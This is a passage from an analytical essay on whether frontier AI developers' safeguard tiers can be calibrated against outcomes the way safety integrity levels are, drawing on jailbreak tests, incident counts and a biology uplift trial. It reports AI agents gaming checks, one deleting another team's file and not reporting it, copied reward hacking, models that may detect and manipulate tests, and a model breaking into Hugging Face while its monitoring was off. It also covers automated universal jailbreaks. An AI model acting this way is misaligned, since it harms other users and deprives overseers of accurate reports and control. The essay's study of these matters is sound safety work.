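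Werling and colleagues know this, so they assume independence only for a first analysis, include a separate step for dependent failures, and train the channels on separate data. Using sensors that work on different physical principles also helps, since darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the same idea inside one large model, with a separate encoder for each type of sensor. But the design merges the encoders' outputs in a shared representation, where one fault could affect all of them, and the paper leaves checking for independence to future work.

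BMW also limits where the system operates. In the examples, the system hands control back to the driver in rain and before construction sites, and the engineers drop automatic lane changes because the required failure rate looks unrealistic. Khlaaf recommends that AI developers in general define the conditions of use before they assess the risk. A measured failure probability applies only under those conditions. General-purpose models have no such defined conditions, and their developers grade safeguards by capability instead.

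The framework measures what the old standards left out, but it doesn't measure failures from bugs in the ordinary software. Werling and colleagues say there is no broadly accepted statistical method for these, so they rely on the ASIL techniques, which they describe as "empirically validated by past projects", to make such faults improbable enough. The voting program that combines the three sensors is simple, but they still set its failure probability to zero in the calculation.

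## What evidence stands behind the safeguard tiers of frontier AI developers?

The leading AI developers base their safeguards on what a model can do, because they can't limit how millions of people use a general-purpose model as neatly as BMW can stop its car from driving itself in the rain. Once a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving real help to somebody who wants to make a biological weapon, the developer applies a set of protections. These safeguard tiers look enough like integrity levels that safety engineers have compared the two.

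### The tiers as they stand

Anthropic published the first such scheme in 2023 and called its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for several kinds of risk. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The last row follows its September 2025 framework.

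| Tier | Trigger | What the developer does | Standard for the protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Maintains or improves its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
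| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model could replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Extends protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | The same, for well-funded teams |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | A widely trusted system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Publishes its capabilities, monitoring and level of risk | A strong argument that it won't |
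| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace because of AI | Security research, full logs of AI development, reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users and company insiders |
| OpenAI, High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Adds safeguards before release | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
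| OpenAI, Critical | The model could open new routes to severe harm | Adds safeguards during development too | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind, CCLs | The model could cause severe harm without added protections | Matches security to the CCL and writes a safety case before release | A company body finds the safety case adequate |

The last column contains no failure rates. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but sets no limit on how often such harm may happen. Anthropic's entries in the column are recommendations to the whole industry. The company expects to meet them for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee this, partly because attackers adapt.

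Google DeepMind matches its critical capability levels to security levels from the RAND Corporation, which grade protection against theft by the kind of attacker it should stop. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", company councils review and approve a response plan, according to the framework text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

OpenAI first used its Critical label on 1 September 2026, for its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released Astra with stronger safeguards. Two weeks before the designation, it had announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting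 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic's earlier policies listed controls for each level, and the company committed not to train or deploy a dangerous model until those controls were in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the elements that such policies shared. Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.

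*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research centre GovAI, describes the other changes. The old policy had tiers for two levels beyond existing models, though Anthropic never clearly defined the higher ones. The new policy covers only the next level. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model has become a recommendation to the industry. The ASL-3 protections remain. Anthropic thus kept the requirements it already meets and removed the stricter ones, which is like deleting the columns for higher safety integrity levels from a technique table in IEC 61508.

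One of Anthropic's reasons was that a fixed list of controls for future models is "overly rigid", so it would rather specify what a developer has to argue. Habli and colleagues proposed something similar for safety software in 2010: a written argument about the product in place of trust in the process. Anthropic also says that a company that pauses alone may let less careful companies take the lead. Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold triggers very expensive protections or a pause, the company has a reason not to notice that it has crossed it.

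Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, because its old policy had an escape clause, but they still worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Others had taken the commitment to pause at face value. One reader, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

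In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models. In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. But the policy only requires the company to analyse the "absolute risk" that remains after its protections, and sets no unit or limit for that risk.

### How far the comparison with SILs holds

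In a short comparison in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call ASLs and CCLs a "potential analogue" of SILs. (Habli also co-wrote the 2010 paper.) They note that industry standards usually back SILs, whereas AI companies set their own levels under voluntary commitments. They mention the long-standing reservations about SILs but still think equivalent standards for AI could be worth pursuing, because these would clarify what process and metrics developers follow.

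The two schemes do share a shape, in that somebody judges how bad the harm could be and then reads off a list of measures. The engineers of the pressure trip, however, began with a tolerable accident rate and worked out how often the trip could fail. To do the same for an AI model, a company would need numbers like the following, which are pure invention. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon, that one in 1,000 of those who succeeded would go on to cause a catastrophe, and that society would tolerate one such catastrophe in 10,000 years. If the safeguards fail against a share p of these people, then

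100 × p × (1/1,000) ≤ 1/10,000 per year, which gives p ≤ 10⁻³

That is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If 1,000 people tried each year, the safeguards would have to be ten times better. The model's tier would stay the same, because it depends on what the model can do, not on how many people try to misuse it.

AI safeguard tiers are closer to aviation's development assurance levels than to safety integrity levels. The aviation levels set objectives for developers but no failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini's criticism of that omission also applies to AI, since the safeguards need to be just as reliable whether or not anyone specifies a rate. Aviation has decades of flight experience as evidence, while AI safeguards have a much shorter record.

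The comparison is weaker still for testing. Attackers look for inputs that will defeat an AI safeguard and can share them with others, while pressure surges are not chosen to defeat a trip. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, whereas a trip has no way to detect whether it is on a test rig or in a real plant. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cut scheming by models from over 10% to under 1%. That tenfold cut equals the width of a SIL band, but a model that had only learned to recognise the test scenarios could produce the same figures.

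A tier also gives no protection if the developer misjudges the model. During a test in July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Safety engineers can make the same mistake by overlooking a hazard and assigning too low a SIL, although their plant doesn't gain new abilities between risk analyses.

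### The tests behind ASL-3

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. It had not established that the model had done so. The protections on the model's use are meant only to stop extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's October 2024 plan had four layers: control over who gets access, classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers as they pass), slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a field, because building a weapon takes many answers.

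Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported the main tests of the classifiers in early 2025, and the company has tested a successor since:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize programme, early version | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test, revised version | 10,000 generated attacks | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | Four people got through all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak |
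| Successor system, January 2026 | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |

These are measurements of the product itself, which most SIL certificates for software don't offer. But they are hard to turn into a failure probability, because the result depends on what counts as a demand. In the public challenge, four of 339 people succeeded. That is a rate of 1.2% per person, which would fall in the SIL 1 band, but about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per chat over 300,000 chats, which would fall in the SIL 4 band.

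Counting people seems more accurate than counting attempts, because somebody who fails can try again. At 4.4% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 16 independent attempts. But the figure per person also depends on who is trying and for how long. The participants were volunteers, and some probably gave up within minutes, while a determined group could work for months. And once one person has a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

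Hours of attack effort may be the best denominator available for a jailbreak rate. The prize programme found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, so by the rule for failure-free tests the true rate was below one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The public challenge then produced one in 3,700 hours. If that is the real rate, and 100 people each spend a working week on it, there are about two chances in three that somebody finds one. The 3,000 hours tested an early version that Anthropic never shipped because it refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The revised version raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but its count of failure-free hours should have started again from zero, as with any repaired program.

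Hours of human testing also stop being a guide to a safeguard's strength when attackers get better tools. In February 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, which had survived thousands of hours of human attempts. The attack sets off many alarms while it runs, so a developer that watches for patterns across requests has a good chance of catching it. This supports having several layers of safeguards, but it also means that overall safety depends on layers for which Anthropic has published no comparable test results.

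Under the company's 2025 policy, release depended on testing that showed realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. The policy did not say how many hours of testing would be enough, or what success rate would be too high. Company leaders judged that the results met the standard. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still make the final determination. The company also promises that its classifiers will be at least as robust as the first ones it tested. An outsider with access could check that promise, which makes it better than most, but keeping it would only ensure that the safeguards are no worse than they were in 2025.

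The judgement may well have been right, but it rests on several quantities that nobody has measured, or at least published: how many people are trying, how often the other layers stop someone who has got past the classifiers, and how much the model's help adds to what that person could have done without it.

### Twelve frameworks, graded

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores, published in December 2025, ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each of the 65 criteria would have scored 54% overall.

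All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the largest probability and severity of harm they would accept. Stelling and colleagues found companies using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

The scores need some caution, partly because the assessors work at SaferAI, which promotes AI risk management, and built their criteria on a framework that SaferAI's Siméon Campos helped write. They acknowledge that they graded what the documents promise, which may differ from what companies do, and that they looked more for the presence of commitments than for their quality. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy came out two months later, so the 34% describes a policy that has since been replaced.

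Another problem, which Stelling and colleagues don't raise, is that their criteria come from industries that have never shown that their process requirements deliver a particular failure rate. A company could raise its score by appointing a risk officer and an audit team without its classifiers stopping any more attacks. The criterion on risk tolerance is different, because a company has to state a limit before anyone can check whether its safeguards stay within it.

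Companies have a legal reason to keep the limit vague. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB-53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A promise to keep risk "sufficiently minimized" is much harder to break than a promise to keep it below 10⁻³. OpenAI (2026) now has a separate governance framework for its duties under Californian and European law, but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

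### Safety cases at OpenAI

A developer that can't give a failure rate for a safeguard tier can at least explain why it thinks the protections are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to do this, and proposed that they adopt the safety case, which is used in industries like nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases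 and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will work on site to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models. IEC 61508 similarly requires assessors to be more independent at higher safety integrity levels. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much like an assessor's confirmation that a supplier followed the SIL 3 process.

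Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for AI so far have been too narrow. These cases tend to rest on testers' failure to make a finished model do anything terrible, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the document only ratifies a decision already made. OpenAI's plan to cover training as well as release addresses part of this criticism. But, as with conventional software, a fuller account of the development process would still not show how often the safeguards fail.

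### The developers' reply

Developers can fairly object that the tiers were offered as precautions, not as claims about failure rates. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 needed it. If the model didn't, the result was extra computing and a few more refused requests, whereas waiting for proof could have led to a great many deaths. The company calls its policy a living document and has been open about how rough its measurements are. In 2024 it dropped a fixed safety margin between its models and the next threshold, because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise one. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

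Precaution is a good reason to start protecting a model early, but it helps much less in deciding when the protections are good enough to release it. Release exposes the public to the risk, so somebody has to conclude that the remaining risk is tolerable, and calling the tier a precaution doesn't provide the missing evidence for that conclusion.

Developers also learn from experience and revise their safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to Constantin, the new system checks every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for tighter safeguards.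 OpenAI could learn from this failure only because it was visible and people survived it. With weapons of mass destruction, as Stelling and colleagues point out, some harms could be irreversible, which leaves little room for learning from accidents. Revisions can also loosen a policy, as Anthropic's did in February.

Under British safety law, regulators expect whoever owns a risk to reduce it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This principle suits the developers' position better than a SIL does because it needs no target rate. It also doesn't rely on multiplying probability by severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a release carried even a negligible chance of wiping out humanity, that calculation would make the risk look infinite, which wouldn't help anyone make a decision. The owner does have to consider each further measure and show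 why it isn't worth taking. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which is an easier test because a very useful model could pass it while a cheap extra safeguard went unused.

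## How could AI safeguard tiers be calibrated against outcomes?

To judge whether an extra safeguard is worth its cost, a company needs to know how much harm it prevents. One way to find out is to check whether models under stricter protections cause less harm than equally capable models under looser ones, for the same amount of use. If they do, the tiers are in the right order, which is a weak form of calibration. Calibration in the stronger sense of the SIL bands would also require a stated rate of harm for each tier that matches the outcomes.

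The condition about capability matters because developers put the strictest protections on the most capable models. Suppose an older model with light protections contributes to two serious incidents a year per million users, and a newer model with heavy protections also contributes to two. The heavy protections may have done nothing, or they may have offset a tenfold rise in the harm the model could help people do. To find out, researchers would have to compare equally capable models, or the same model, under different protections.

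### How long without a catastrophe?

The rule for failure-free tests also applies to catastrophes. A model-year is one model in public use for one year. Showing with 95% confidence that a tier keeps catastrophes below one per 100 model-years takes about 300 model-years without a catastrophe, or 15 years with 20 such models in service. That limit is also far too loose, because 20 models that only just met it would cause a catastrophe about every five years. If society tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 years, as in the weapons example, showing that the limit is met would take 30,000 years without one.

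Model-years are also a crude unit, because a model with a thousand users counts as much as one with a hundred million. Developers keep replacing models and changing safeguards, so most of the 300 model-years would come from systems that no longer exist.

Attempts at misuse are easier to collect. By the same rule, 30,000 failed attempts would show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 succeed, but only if the attempts are independent and resemble real ones. If 300 testers made 100 attempts each and every tester stuck to one trick, the attempts would count as only about 300 independent trials, enough to show that fewer than 1 in 100 succeed. If all the testers used jailbreaks they had found online, their failures would be weak evidence that a group able to invent a new one would also fail.

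Real attempts to get past AI safeguards are not independent. In November 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of the messages got past the models' safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent the average number, about 1,260, would be practically certain to succeed. But only 26% of the participants succeeded, and they did so 133 times each on average. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, which would explain part of the gap. Skill and reusable tricks probably explain much of the rest, so a long list of failed attempts may mostly show what unskilled people can't do.

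### The precedent of biosafety levels

Anthropic named its tiers after biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 and are about forty years older. The World Health Organization's first laboratory manual, published in 1983, gave detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a level 3 laboratory must be separate from other work and have double-door entry, filtered air and lower air pressure inside than outside.

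These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence about how many infections they prevent. In a 2008 review, Tjeerd Kimman and two colleagues found only scarce, fragmented data on how well equipment and laboratories contain germs. Many practices came from experience and expert judgement, most laboratory infections had no identified cause, and nobody knew how much any particular measure contributed. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, a later review, also reports that the route of infection remains poorly defined in most cases. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* calls for evidence to replace biosafety "folklore". Its open questions include how often technicians should recertify safety cabinets and how they should measure leaks.

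In 1976, Pike reported 3,921 laboratory infections, about 4.4% of them fatal. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many people worked in laboratories and for how long, and to compare biosafety levels, we would need those figures for each level. Even then, the rates would be hard to compare, because level 4 laboratories handle more dangerous germs, which could raise their infection rate, and probably have better-trained staff, which could lower it.

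Hours at a given biosafety level also cover very different kinds of work. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* argues that containment should depend on the exposure a procedure creates, so the same organism may need different containment in different experiments. AI tiers that depend only on the model have a similar weakness, because a model answering questions in a chat window creates less exposure than the same model running unattended on a company's servers.

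Without outcome data, assessors can only check compliance. In 2016 and 2017, assessors scored 32 high-containment laboratories in Europe against a list of requirements, with 1.00 as the top score. Ventilation scores ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, according to *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories*. A laboratory can use its scores to decide what to repair, but no one can tell from them whether staff at a laboratory that scored 0.58 catch more infections than staff at one that scored 1.00.

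### Near misses and incident reports

When accidents are rare, engineers count the events that come before them. Short estimated signalling failures from railway accidents by assuming a ratio between the two. An AI developer could try the reverse, counting successful jailbreaks and multiplying by the chance that one leads to a catastrophe. Nobody knows that chance, so this can't produce a catastrophe rate.

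Counting precursors could show whether one tier is safer than another. As with SILs, a tenfold difference between tiers shows up after about ten events in the worse one, and if precursors are a thousand times as common as catastrophes, ten precursors will occur about a thousand times sooner than ten catastrophes. But the comparison assumes that safeguards reduce precursors and catastrophes in the same proportion. A classifier that stops amateurs but fails against a well-funded team would make precursors much rarer while hardly changing the risk of catastrophe.

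Precursors can also be hard to reconstruct. When METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it lacked some of the agents' communications and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of its analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts.

Public incident reports have the same problem as Pike's count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, collected from public posts and sorted by a language model. It classes 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't include the number of tasks agents carried out. If use of agents quadrupled in a year, severe reports could double even though agents had become half as likely to cause a severe incident. People also post more about failures that are new or funny.

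### Misuse that developers find themselves

Developers know how much people use their models, and they use monitors to detect misuse. But the number of cases they find depends on how good the monitor is. If a company improved its monitor from catching half of all misuse to catching 90%, its reported misuse would rise by 80% even if users' behavior stayed the same.

An auditor could correct for this by planting 100 realistic attempts at misuse without telling the monitoring team. If the monitor flags 90, it probably catches about 90% of attempts like those. A company could also run two monitors that work differently. Suppose one finds 100 cases, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first monitor caught half of the second's cases, so it probably catches about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 200. Together the monitors found 140, so they probably missed about 60.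 Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate is too low if both monitors miss the same subtle cases, which seems likely when the people behind those cases are trying to hide.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, can help estimate in dollars how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. If a company offers $100,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it for a year, finding one probably takes skilled people more than $100,000 worth of effort. The inference fails if the right people never heard of the prize, or if somebody found a jailbreak and preferred to use it. Prizes are also still small compared with what a state or a rich terrorist group could spend. When Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026, the prizes came to $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

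### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, which it runs on models from many developers. The benchmark most relevant to misaligned AI measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the checks on a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes, as an example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

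Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. It has tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
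| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If GPT-6.2 Astra had 125 runs, five for each scenario, its 0.8% came from a single run, and its true rate could be almost 4%.

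The table doesn't list safeguards, and its rates come from scenarios Gray Swan wrote to test whether agents would cheat, not from real work. Ordinary tasks may tempt agents to cheat less often or more strongly, so a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day can't use the 0.8% rate to predict 8,000 cases of cheating.

Cheating is hard to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and avoids the problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks that a program can detect when an agent takes one. NIST, the US government's standards institute, used a tool to look for cheating in transcripts of its own earlier tests. People confirmed every case NIST counted, but it warns that the tool may have missed others.

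Testing one agent at a time can also badly underestimate how often agents cheat in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is a software analogue of common-cause failure, and it means that a thousand agents working together are far from a thousand independent trials.

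The tracker's weapons benchmarks come closer to measuring what a safeguard tier is meant to achieve. They give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons from each of 54 models. GPT-6.2 Astra provided help in 1.4% of attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a persistent attacker has a higher chance of getting help.

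Researchers could use these figures for a first check on the order of the tiers, by testing whether attacks succeed less often against models under stricter protections. They should compare models from the same developer, because differences between companies could hide the effect of the tier, as differences between suppliers may have done on the C-130J. The check would show whether the safeguards are harder to break, but not whether they prevent harm. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks.

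### A trial with 153 novices

Breaking a safeguard does harm only if the model then helps someone do something they couldn't have done otherwise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a randomized trial.

The trial had 153 participants, recruited around Boston and randomly split into two groups. They were mostly undergraduates, and all had almost no experience of laboratory biology. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus that gene therapists use. Participants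 had no protocols and no teacher, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had made them.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Chance of a gap this favourable to AI if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 76% |
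| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |
| Growing cells, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

So AI did not help novices finish the whole sequence, but it did seem to help them along the way. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

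The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, four times the size of the trial's groups. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial left out much of what a real attacker would find difficult. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate the worst case, and models have improved a great deal since 2025.

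Still, the trial is the best outcome evidence available on the trigger for a safeguard tier. The AI group could use Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic first activated ASL-3. The trial suggests that AI gave complete novices modest help. But Anthropic attached no number to "significantly" in its trigger, so nobody can say whether 1.4 times meets it, and the data don't exclude a doubling.

The trial didn't test the protections, because the classifiers were off. Adding a third group with a fully protected model would test them. The researchers would have to set the classifiers to treat the harmless virus as dangerous, since otherwise the classifiers might let every question through. If the third group did no better than the internet group, the protections would have removed the model's contribution, at least for novices who weren't trying hard to get round them.

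The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, which is a possible conflict of interest. The funders had no authority over the design.

### Who would have to share what

No single organisation holds all the data that calibration needs:

| Who | What to collect and share | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Use of each model under each set of protections, in users, conversations and hours of agent work | Rates of misuse and incidents |
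| AI companies | The date and nature of every change to the protections | Comparisons of one model before and after a change |
| Auditors | Results of planted misuse attempts, and checks that companies count cases the same way | Misuse figures corrected for what the monitor misses |
| Governments | Incidents and near misses from all companies, including secret cases | Totals large enough to compare tiers |
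| Governments | Repeated trials with protected and unprotected models | Estimates of how much help gets past the protections |

AI companies, like the makers of safety systems, have reasons to withhold some of this information, and publishing the details of a successful jailbreak would also help other attackers. A trusted intermediary of the kind Graydon and Holloway proposed for safety software could publish the rates and keep the cases secret.

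A company could learn a lot without sharing anything by switching on each new layer of protection for a randomly chosen half of its accounts first and for the rest a month later. The two groups would use the same model and differ only in the new layer, so differences in model capability would not distort the comparison. The drawback is that half the accounts would wait a month for protection they could have had at once. Many people would find that unacceptable for a layer against mass-casualty weapons, but it seems reasonable for lesser harms such as fraud.

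### What the EU code and the White House accord require

Europe has gone furthest in writing down such duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, make the tiers "measurable", and justify how using them keeps risk acceptable, with a safety margin. However, "measurable" refers to what triggers a tier, and a company may estimate the remaining risk in words such as "moderate". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must set it in advance, so they can't easily loosen it just before a release.

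Signatories must also monitor their models after release, and the code suggests methods such as bug bounties and incident forms. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within a set time of learning that their model was involved: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the causes, any safeguards that failed and any near misses that seem connected with the incident.

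That list does not include the amount of use. Companies must describe in a separate report how people use a model, but no rule requires them to give the usage figures needed to calculate an incident rate. The AI Office could therefore end up with a better version of Pike's count but still no incident rate. It could easily fix this by also asking for the amount of use with each report.

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These requirements concern how a company runs itself, as do those that maturity models grade. The administration's separate framework for advanced models has no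 process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, according to sources quoted in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026).

Outside auditors could still help. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire them by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. If those standards require companies to record use and misuse for each set of protections, the auditors will be able to check those records.
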